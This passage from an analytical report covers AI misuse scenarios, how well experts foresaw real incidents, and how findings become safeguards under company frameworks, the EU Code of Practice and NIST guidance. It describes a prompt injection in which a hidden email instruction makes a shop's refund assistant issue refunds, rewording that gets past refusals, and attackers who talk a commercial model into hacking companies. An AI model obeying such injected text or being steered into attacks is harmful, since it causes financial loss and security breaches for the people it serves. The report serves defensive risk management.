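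Vague scenarios also match easily. GTG-1002 can earn any of the three judgements, depending on how one describes it:

- "AI makes hacking more automated" was foreseen.
- "AI agents run most of a campaign against many organisations" was partly foreseen.
- "Spies pose as security testers and talk a commercial model into breaking into companies" was missed.

Long lists make it even more likely that an analyst searching them after an incident will find a match by chance. The four groups of experts together produced about fifty kinds of misuse and stories. If each had a 5% chance of resembling a given incident by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The lists overlap heavily, so it may be fairer to count 20 separate ideas, but even then the chance is 64%.

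The table's counts of three foreseen, three partly foreseen and two missed therefore don't measure the experts' foresight. Splitting the lure at Binance into a fake recruiter and an infected file would raise the foreseen count to four, even though the experts' predictions would be the same.

Hindsight bias adds to the problem, because people who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Binance's encounter with the attackers in June now looks like an obvious warning, since they had learned an engineer's role and later targeted him again. But The Block reports that Binance says it stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar methods. In June, this one must have looked like another success. A one-in-58 chance of losing $6 billion would still have justified a lot of extra work, but nobody at the time knew the odds or the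 amount at stake.

The known facts may also change after an analyst has made the comparison. On the day after the theft, the experts quoted in The National saw no sign that AI had played a part. Four days later, Binance reported the hijacked AI tool. An analyst who classified the incident on the first day would have called it an ordinary theft.

Choosing novel incidents can have the opposite effect, making the experts look worse than a random sample would. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel cases it found rather than typical misuse, and novel cases are the least likely to appear in an old scenario.

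A fairer test would mix real incidents with invented ones and ask people who don't know which is which to judge whether each one matches the scenario. If they matched it to eight of ten real incidents but also to seven of ten invented ones, the matches would be very weak evidence that the scenario predicted the real incidents. They would be some evidence if only one of the invented incidents matched.

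### Why a missing case doesn't refute a scenario

Several of the best-known scenarios resemble none of the five incidents. These include the driverless car used as a weapon, the drones over the stadium, the explosives in the harbour and the spoiled vaccine. Five incidents are too few to show that such attacks don't happen, especially since three of them come from a company that sells a language model.

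The Next Web reports six cases in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons. Freelancers in Russia worked on a swarm of autonomous drones that destroy themselves on impact, and a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. These people were building their own weapons, whereas the hackers in the white paper's stadium scenario take over someone else's civilian drones. The cases therefore support the general worry about drone swarms more than they support that scenario.

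If nobody has carried out the attack a scenario describes, the scenario may only be early. An event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 59% chance of not happening in five years (0.9⁵), so its absence since 2022 would hardly count against the scenario. If someone had put the chance at 60% a year, the probability of five years without an attack would be only about 1% (0.4⁵). But the white paper gives no frequencies for its scenarios, which makes them almost impossible to refute. The story of the kidney patient is set in 2030, so it isn't due yet.

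A warning can also prevent the event that would have confirmed it. A United Nations scenario describes a bomb attack involving morphed passport photographs, which Germany has moved to ban. If no such attack happens there, Germany's move may have worked, or perhaps nobody was planning one.

Some kinds of misuse would also go unnoticed. If a patient falsified his laboratory values and then lost his new kidney, the doctors might well attribute the loss to ordinary rejection. Somebody would have to retest the original blood sample to discover that the values were wrong. An attack on a full stadium, however, would be on the news within minutes, so a lack of reports is evidence that none has happened.

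## From findings to protective measures

After a team has found an entry point, somebody has to decide what to do about it, pay for it and check that it works. The online shop with the refund assistant might record its first finding like this:

| | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An instruction hidden in a customer's e-mail can make the assistant issue a refund |
| Measure | The payment program compares every refund with the order records and holds any that don't match |
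| Owner | Head of payments |
| Test | Thirty forged requests before launch, and again after every change of language model |
| Residual risk | Up to one bad refund in ten still passes |
| Review | 1 March, or earlier if the shop adds a new kind of payout |

Without a named owner for the problem, the developers and the payments department may each assume that the other is dealing with it. The owner needs enough authority to change the payment program, but shouldn't be the only judge of whether the change worked. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice for companies that make the most advanced general-purpose AI models, separates these two jobs. An executive who runs research or products manages the risk, and another executive, who must not run either, monitors how well that works.

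If the check let one bad refund in ten through, it would block all thirty forged requests only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so blocking all thirty is fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in ten. Similar evidence for a rate below one in a hundred would take about 300 requests, all blocked. But this calculation only covers requests like those in the test, and a thief will look for a different kind, so someone who knows how the check works should also try to beat it. The European Code similarly calls for safeguards that hold up when people attack them.

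Somebody then has to accept the residual risk or pay for more protection. Companies that sign the Code promise to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, because models improve after the assessment, tests can miss abilities, and people find ways around safeguards. For example, a shop that can afford one bad refund in ten should probably aim for at most one in twenty.

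A review date alone is not enough, because the shop may replace its language model the day after a review. Signatories of the Code must write down in advance which conditions would undermine their reasons for accepting a risk. They also promise to update their assessment after changes such as new tools, or after a serious incident or near miss, including one involving a similar model. If they change a model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. For their most capable models, they must send the EU's AI Office an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

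### What a measure does to a scenario

Measures interrupt a scenario in different places, and most places allow both a technical and an organisational measure:

| Effect | Technical example | Organisational example |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the entry point | Switch off an AI service that nobody uses | Stop collecting data about individual workers |
| Makes a step harder | Ask for a second proof of identity | Have two people approve each change to a safety rule |
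| Detects misuse | Raise an alarm at many near-identical requests | Have an independent body watch the transplant waiting list |
| Limits harm | Cap the withdrawals that one system can sign | Give suppliers access only to the records they need |
| Aids recovery | Return to a copy of the model from before the attack | Report the attack to the police, who can warn other users |

Removing an entry point is the most dependable option, but it usually makes the system less useful. If the shop stopped the assistant from issuing refunds, its employees would have to issue them all. As a compromise, Beyerer and Müller-Quade suggest switching off abilities only in certain places, at certain times or in certain situations. A construction machine, for example, could have some functions that work only on its own site.

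Making a step of an attack harder mostly delays the attacker. For example, a system that takes spoken orders can combine voice recognition with other proof of identity, and keep checking in case someone else takes over partway through. A patient attacker may still get through, especially if AI makes each attempt easier.

Detection helps only if somebody can respond before the harm is done, while limits on harm work even if nobody is paying attention. Beyerer and Müller-Quade point out that a person who controls a less autonomous system can stop many attacks directly, but the supervisor of a highly autonomous system can intervene in time only by watching its behaviour closely.

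Recovery is easy to forget because a misuse scenario usually ends with the harm. It is also harder for a system that keeps learning. Suppose an attacker feeds such a system false examples for three weeks. Reinstalling the software won't help if the company then reloads what the system learned from them. Beyerer and Müller-Quade propose deleting new training data, or marking it as unsafe, after a failed identity check or an interruption in power or communication. They also suggest having a person confirm what the system has learned before the system uses it. A company that does this has a trustworthy version to restore.

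Technical and organisational measures often depend on each other. Beyerer and Müller-Quade want a system's safety rules to be locked so that its own learning cannot change them, and want at least two people to start and approve any necessary change. An impatient employee could skip the second approval if the rules were not locked, and anyone with the key could change them alone if no second approval were required.

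They also recommend weighing each measure's costs against its benefits, and warn that some measures may be illegal or ethically unacceptable even if they work. For example, a company could catch more fake job interviews by reading its employees' private messages, but that would misuse the employees' data.

### Layers that fail together

Since no single safeguard has proved sufficient, developers rely on several. Zhang uses the common comparison to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat that slips through a hole in one slice will probably hit the next. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1³).

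But suppose half of each layer's misses come from a weakness that all the layers share. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks when tested alone, but about 5% of attacks now get past every layer, fifty times as many as before. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce that figure, while one that misses 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons would cut it to about 0.5%.

Protective layers can share a weakness. Geofencing, for example, keeps a drone out of certain areas by its coordinates. If two geofences from different manufacturers read the same satellite signal, an attacker who fakes the signal defeats both. Beyerer and Müller-Quade therefore suggest that a drone also use its own sensors to check whether its surroundings look like a place where it may fly. An attacker would then have to fool those sensors as well as fake the signal.

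According to NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), language models trained to refuse harmful requests often comply when somebody rewords the request or adds text to it. A developer might add a second model to screen the first one's answers, but if the second is a copy of the first, wording that gets past one may well get past the other.

People and passwords can also be shared weaknesses. An alarm, a log and a backup protect very little if one administrator's account can switch off the alarm, edit the log and delete the backup.

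A team can look for such weaknesses by writing down what each layer depends on. For the shop, the list might be:

| Layer | Depends on |
|---|---|
| The assistant ignores hidden instructions | Language model |
| The assistant's summary warns of odd requests | Language model |
| An employee approves the refund | The summary, staff login |
| The payment program checks the order records | Order database, staff login |
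| The bank refuses refunds above a daily total | The bank |

The team then crosses out one dependency at a time. A failure of the language model weakens the first three layers, and a stolen staff login weakens the third and possibly the fourth. The bank's daily limit still works after both failures, provided that nobody can raise it with a staff login. The shop should therefore keep that limit even if it has never needed it.

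### From banned accounts to new safeguards

A company can learn from records of misuse which protective measures to change. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic, after studying 832 accounts it had banned, expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores. Classifiers are programs that sort harmless requests from suspicious ones. Anthropic is also developing signals for agents that carry out many steps on their own.

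On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests as they arrive, such as those for ransomware or for stealing large amounts of data. Other requests could come from an attacker or from someone defending a computer system. Anthropic sends the riskier of these through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders keep using the models for their work.

This is a documented path from observed misuse to changed safeguards, but Guru and colleagues report no before-and-after measure of its effect. Counting banned accounts wouldn't provide one. If bans fell from 100 a month to 60, the missing 40 attackers might have given up, switched to another company's model or learned to avoid detection. The classifiers also learn from people Anthropic caught, so they may get better at catching similar people while still missing the others.

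Anthropic could test part of the effect by running past requests through both the old and new classifiers. The requests would need to include misuse that Anthropic had not used to build the new classifiers, and a sample of legitimate security work. The comparison would show how many more harmful requests the new classifiers block and how many more harmless ones, but not whether attackers go elsewhere.

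Harmless requests matter because most people affected by restrictions on security work are doing nothing wrong. Someone who checks a hospital's network for weaknesses asks a model for much the same help as someone who wants to break in. Suppose 980 defenders and 20 attackers ask for such help, and a filter blocks 196 of the defenders and 18 of the attackers, or about eleven defenders for every attacker. If 150 of the blocked defenders regain access by proving who they are, the ratio falls below three to one.

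Verification is probably the best answer to this objection, but it is harder for some people than others. A bank's security team can easily prove what it does, while a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no employer to vouch for them. A verified account is also worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and criminals already trade in stolen access to AI. The provider therefore has to keep monitoring accounts after verifying them, and should offer people without a well-known employer another way to qualify.

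More precise restrictions would reduce the burden further. The European Code gives the example of lowering biological risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medicine. It acknowledges that this takes more technical effort than a blunt restriction.

### Threat scenarios in company frameworks

The companies that build the most advanced models also use scenarios when deciding whether to release them. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that most of these companies' safety frameworks describe structured exercises to identify extreme risks.

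Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, is a detailed example. It replaced the company's Frontier AI Framework, whose version 1.1 dates from February 2025 according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, identifies the threat scenarios that could lead to it, and lists the abilities a model would need to contribute to each. In one scenario, AI finds and exploits flaws in popular software that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. It does this much more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without the most advanced AI.

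Meta usually tests the model without its safeguards and assigns it one of three levels. A model at the lowest level could not "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios, and Meta may release it. A model that could substantially contribute once released is high-risk, and Meta promises to hold it back until safeguards have reduced the risk to the lowest level. A model is critical if it could substantially contribute while Meta is still developing it, or if it would uniquely enable a scenario and no adequate safeguard is available. Meta also makes further development of a critical model conditional on reducing the risk.

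Before a release, Meta assesses the residual risk, usually by going through the scenarios again with the safeguards in place. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk then decides whether to approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta reviews the framework at least once a year. Its process therefore covers most of what the shop's record contains: a finding, a measure, an owner, a test, a residual risk and a review date.

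However, Meta's table of risk levels gives no number for "substantially", so the judgment can depend on who interprets the word. Suppose a model raises a group's chance of a successful attack from 2% to 3%. One executive could call that a substantial contribution because the chance has risen by half, while another could call it negligible because the attack would still fail 97% of the time.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a lack of known methods explains only part of the low scores.

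Three of their findings are directly relevant to scenarios. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. For important decisions, such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

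The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and that scoring involves judgement. Their criteria come from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment, so a company with a different idea of good risk management may object to the criteria themselves.

Meta published its second version after this assessment. That version names the executives who decide and describes workshops with experts to find new scenarios. Meta also admits it can't claim to have anticipated every threat. But some of the flexible wording remains. For a critical model, Meta promises to protect the weights (the trained parameters) only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

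### When scenarios become paperwork

A company could write forty scenarios because a rule requires them and then release its model as planned. The paperwork might even do harm by making people believe that someone has dealt with the risk.

It is best to decide in advance which results would change the plan. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control. For example, a company might promise that if its model solves half of a set of realistic break-in tasks, it will not release the model until its safeguards stop 95% of test attacks. An executive could still break that promise, but the specific thresholds would make it hard to claim that the company had kept it.

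Companies could also count how often their scenarios led to a new measure or a delay. If forty scenarios in a year led to neither, the product may have been unusually safe, but an outsider would have good reason to look at how the team produced the scenarios. The number of overdue reviews would also be useful and would reveal nothing to an attacker.

Legal penalties can make vague wording more attractive to companies. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a company's own framework, and that it is unclear what counts as a violation. It is much harder to fine a company for breaking a promise of "appropriate" safeguards than for breaking a promise to stop 95% of test attacks, because missing a numerical target is easier to prove. A law like this works better if it also sets a minimum for what the framework must contain.

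### How much to publish

Meta publishes its scenarios in outline but withholds the full list of steps and the abilities they require, because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. A detailed scenario could save an attacker some planning. The danger is greatest when the steps are hard to discover and the vulnerability is hard to fix, as with some biological weapons. It is smaller when a software maker has already fixed the flaw, although an attacker can still use the scenario against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

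But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If Meta had overlooked an easy route to one of its outcomes, outside experts would probably not notice from a two-line summary. The best way to address the worry about instructing attackers is therefore to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public can learn who the actor is, where the misuse begins and which measure is supposed to stop it, while independent testers and the authorities can also see the steps.

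Broadly, signatories to the European Code give the AI Office their full reports, except what national security law obliges them to withhold, and publish summaries where necessary. They also give some outside evaluators free access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by up to 30 business days, which gives it time to close an entry point before others read about it. It can delay longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase the risk.

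### What the European Union and NIST ask for

The Code covers scenarios in a single sentence, in which signatories promise to develop "appropriate" scenarios, in an appropriate number and level of detail, for each serious risk they identify. They must then use these scenarios to model the risk, with methods at least as good as the best available, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability and an amount in euros, or a word such as "moderate".

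This leaves a lot to the AI Office's judgment. One company could divide a scenario into steps and give each a probability, while another could write a paragraph and call the risk moderate. The requirement to use the best available methods would help the AI Office object to the paragraph, but only if it has staff who know those methods. The chairs who led the drafting wanted the unit responsible for AI safety to grow to 100 people.

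The incident reports that the Code requires are also a source of new findings. A company has to send a first report within two days of learning that its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The final report has to explain the chain of events, including how anyone got around the safeguards. The company can then compare this explanation step by step with the scenarios it wrote before the release.

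The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies don't have to sign the Code and may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2026. The drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations for the riskiest models. They warned that the Act's threshold, 10²⁵ calculations during training, might soon cover hundreds of models.

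All this protects the shop with the refund assistant indirectly at best. Its supplier may have to assess the language model, but nobody assesses what the shop has connected the model to. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the AI Act itself pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the Code demands extensive measures against it. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as those in education or the courts, would apply to some organisations that use AI, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

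In the United States, NIST offers voluntary guidelines, mainly for the original developers of powerful general-purpose models. They set seven objectives, from identifying possible misuse and planning for it to monitoring the released model and disclosing how the developer manages the risk. They also give other organisations a role. A cloud provider can help protect a model's weights, for example, and an app store can watch for applications that people misuse. Sharing the work this way suits scenarios in which another organisation, not the developer, can close the entry point.

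NIST's guidelines on managing misuse risk are still a draft, not a finished American standard, but a company can use them as advice. NIST released the second public version in January 2025, after more than 70 experts commented on the first. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no further step since the consultation closed on 15 March 2025.

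NIST acknowledges that scenarios have limits. A developer may lack the time, equipment or rare expertise that a real attacker has, and some tests would be too dangerous or unethical to carry out realistically. Many attacks require materials or equipment as well as a model, so controls on dangerous materials may do more to prevent them than anything the developer does.

### Vivid cases and common ones

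Meta's framework covers only outcomes that meet four criteria. The outcome must have a plausible route leading to it that Meta can simulate. The harm must be catastrophic and either immediate or impossible to repair. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, for example at the same scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.

Most of the harm people currently do with AI would fail at least one of these tests. A woman whose former partner spreads fake intimate pictures of her suffers serious harm, but not a catastrophe as Meta defines it. Meta says it handles serious harms that fall outside the framework through other processes. NIST's guidelines are broader and cover fake intimate pictures and sexual images of children as well as biological weapons.

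Critics can fairly object that dramatic scenarios may draw money and attention away from common, smaller harms such as fraud. Comparing expected damage does not settle which should take priority, because nobody can estimate the chance of rare catastrophes well enough. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, while 20,000 people a year each lose $2,000 to AI-assisted fraud. The expected damage is $10 million a year from the catastrophe and $40 million from the fraud. But if the chance of the catastrophe is really one in 100, its expected damage rises to $100 million a year.

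The better argument for studying catastrophes separately is that people can't learn from them by trial and error. A company that tries a new fraud filter will know within weeks whether complaints have fallen, but it can't wait for a few biological attacks to see which safeguard works. This is a reason to give catastrophes their own budget, but not to take that budget from the people who handle complaints about fraud or fake pictures.

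Some measures protect against both AI misuse and ordinary crime. Meta's scenarios include large-scale scams that AI runs with little human help, from choosing victims to moving the money. A bank that delays unusual transfers would hinder these scams as well as ordinary fraud, so a team with little money could start with such measures.

### Repeated checks by outsiders

Beyerer and Müller-Quade called on politicians to require regular outside checks of selected AI systems for possible misuse, even after the authorities have approved the systems. They meant systems whose misuse could do severe harm and affect very many people, such as those in energy networks, trains, cars, aircraft and medicine. The outside bodies could also issue certificates, but governments would first have to set up or expand such bodies.

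One inspection is not enough because a system and its surroundings keep changing. If an entry point can appear at any time and inspectors come once a year, it stays open for six months on average before they get a chance to find it. With quarterly inspections, the average falls to six weeks. An extra inspection after each major change would shorten that time further and probably find more than another inspection on a fixed date.

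Beyerer and Müller-Quade also suggest a cheaper check that companies could run between inspections. The manufacturer and the customer each keep a copy of the same system, give both copies the same test data at set intervals, and compare the results. A difference may mean someone has tampered with one of the copies. A flaw built into both copies won't show up in the comparison, so this check can't replace an inspection for design flaws.

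Certification takes time and special equipment. Beyerer and Müller-Quade admit that such organisational measures are often expensive, but consider them unavoidable where misuse could do great damage. An inspector whom the manufacturer chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, so it might be better for a public body to assign the inspectors.

Their proposal has only partly become reality. The European Code gives outside evaluators access to the most advanced models, but it doesn't cover a hospital's matching system or a train's control system. Many AI companies don't describe even internal checks of this kind. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

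### When a developer can't take a model back

Most of these measures work only if someone can still change the system after finding a problem. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can update a filter, watch for misuse, block an account or switch the model off. If the developer releases the model's weights, it loses all of these options once people have downloaded them. Zhang points out that users can then remove the safeguards, retrain the model and pass on copies.

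A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do the whole analysis before the release. It should test the model as an attacker would use it, without external filters and after an attempt to train away its refusals. A filter on the developer's own website doesn't protect against someone who runs the model on their own hardware, so the developer can't count it when estimating the residual risk.

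Zhang also wants developers to specify which attackers they are worried about before they test, as medical researchers write down their plan before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that finds its model useful to a trained biologist could decide afterwards that it was only worried about beginners. Outsiders who notice the change might still persuade the company to restrict the model, but not after an open-weight release, because the company can't restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

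Tests before the release can't remove all doubt about whether a system is safe. Zhang quotes machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The developer has to decide how much doubt to accept, knowing that it can't correct the decision later.

Developers often argue that a new model adds little to what people can already download. How much it adds is a sensible question, and NIST's guidelines also cover the additional risk a model introduces. The open models already available may be strong. For example, when OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and other open-weight models did about as well.

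Small increases in risk accumulate. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, the total risk rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed starting point, such as the models available two years earlier.

A developer can keep some ability to correct mistakes by releasing a model in stages. The European Commission's Code gives this as an example of a safeguard, in which a company limits access to vetted users at first, widens it as it learns from monitoring, and holds back the weights. Suppose a company offers the model through its own service for six months and finds that criminals mainly use it to break into small firms. It can then improve the safeguards or decide against publishing the weights. During those six months, however, researchers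 and small companies can't freely adapt or study the model, and the company will still miss any misuse that criminals hide.

After an open-weight release, most of the remaining protective measures depend on others besides the developer. Banks can delay suspicious transfers, software makers can repair flaws, and laboratories can check who orders dangerous material. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights should therefore warn them which scenarios to prepare for, far enough ahead of the release to give them time to act.
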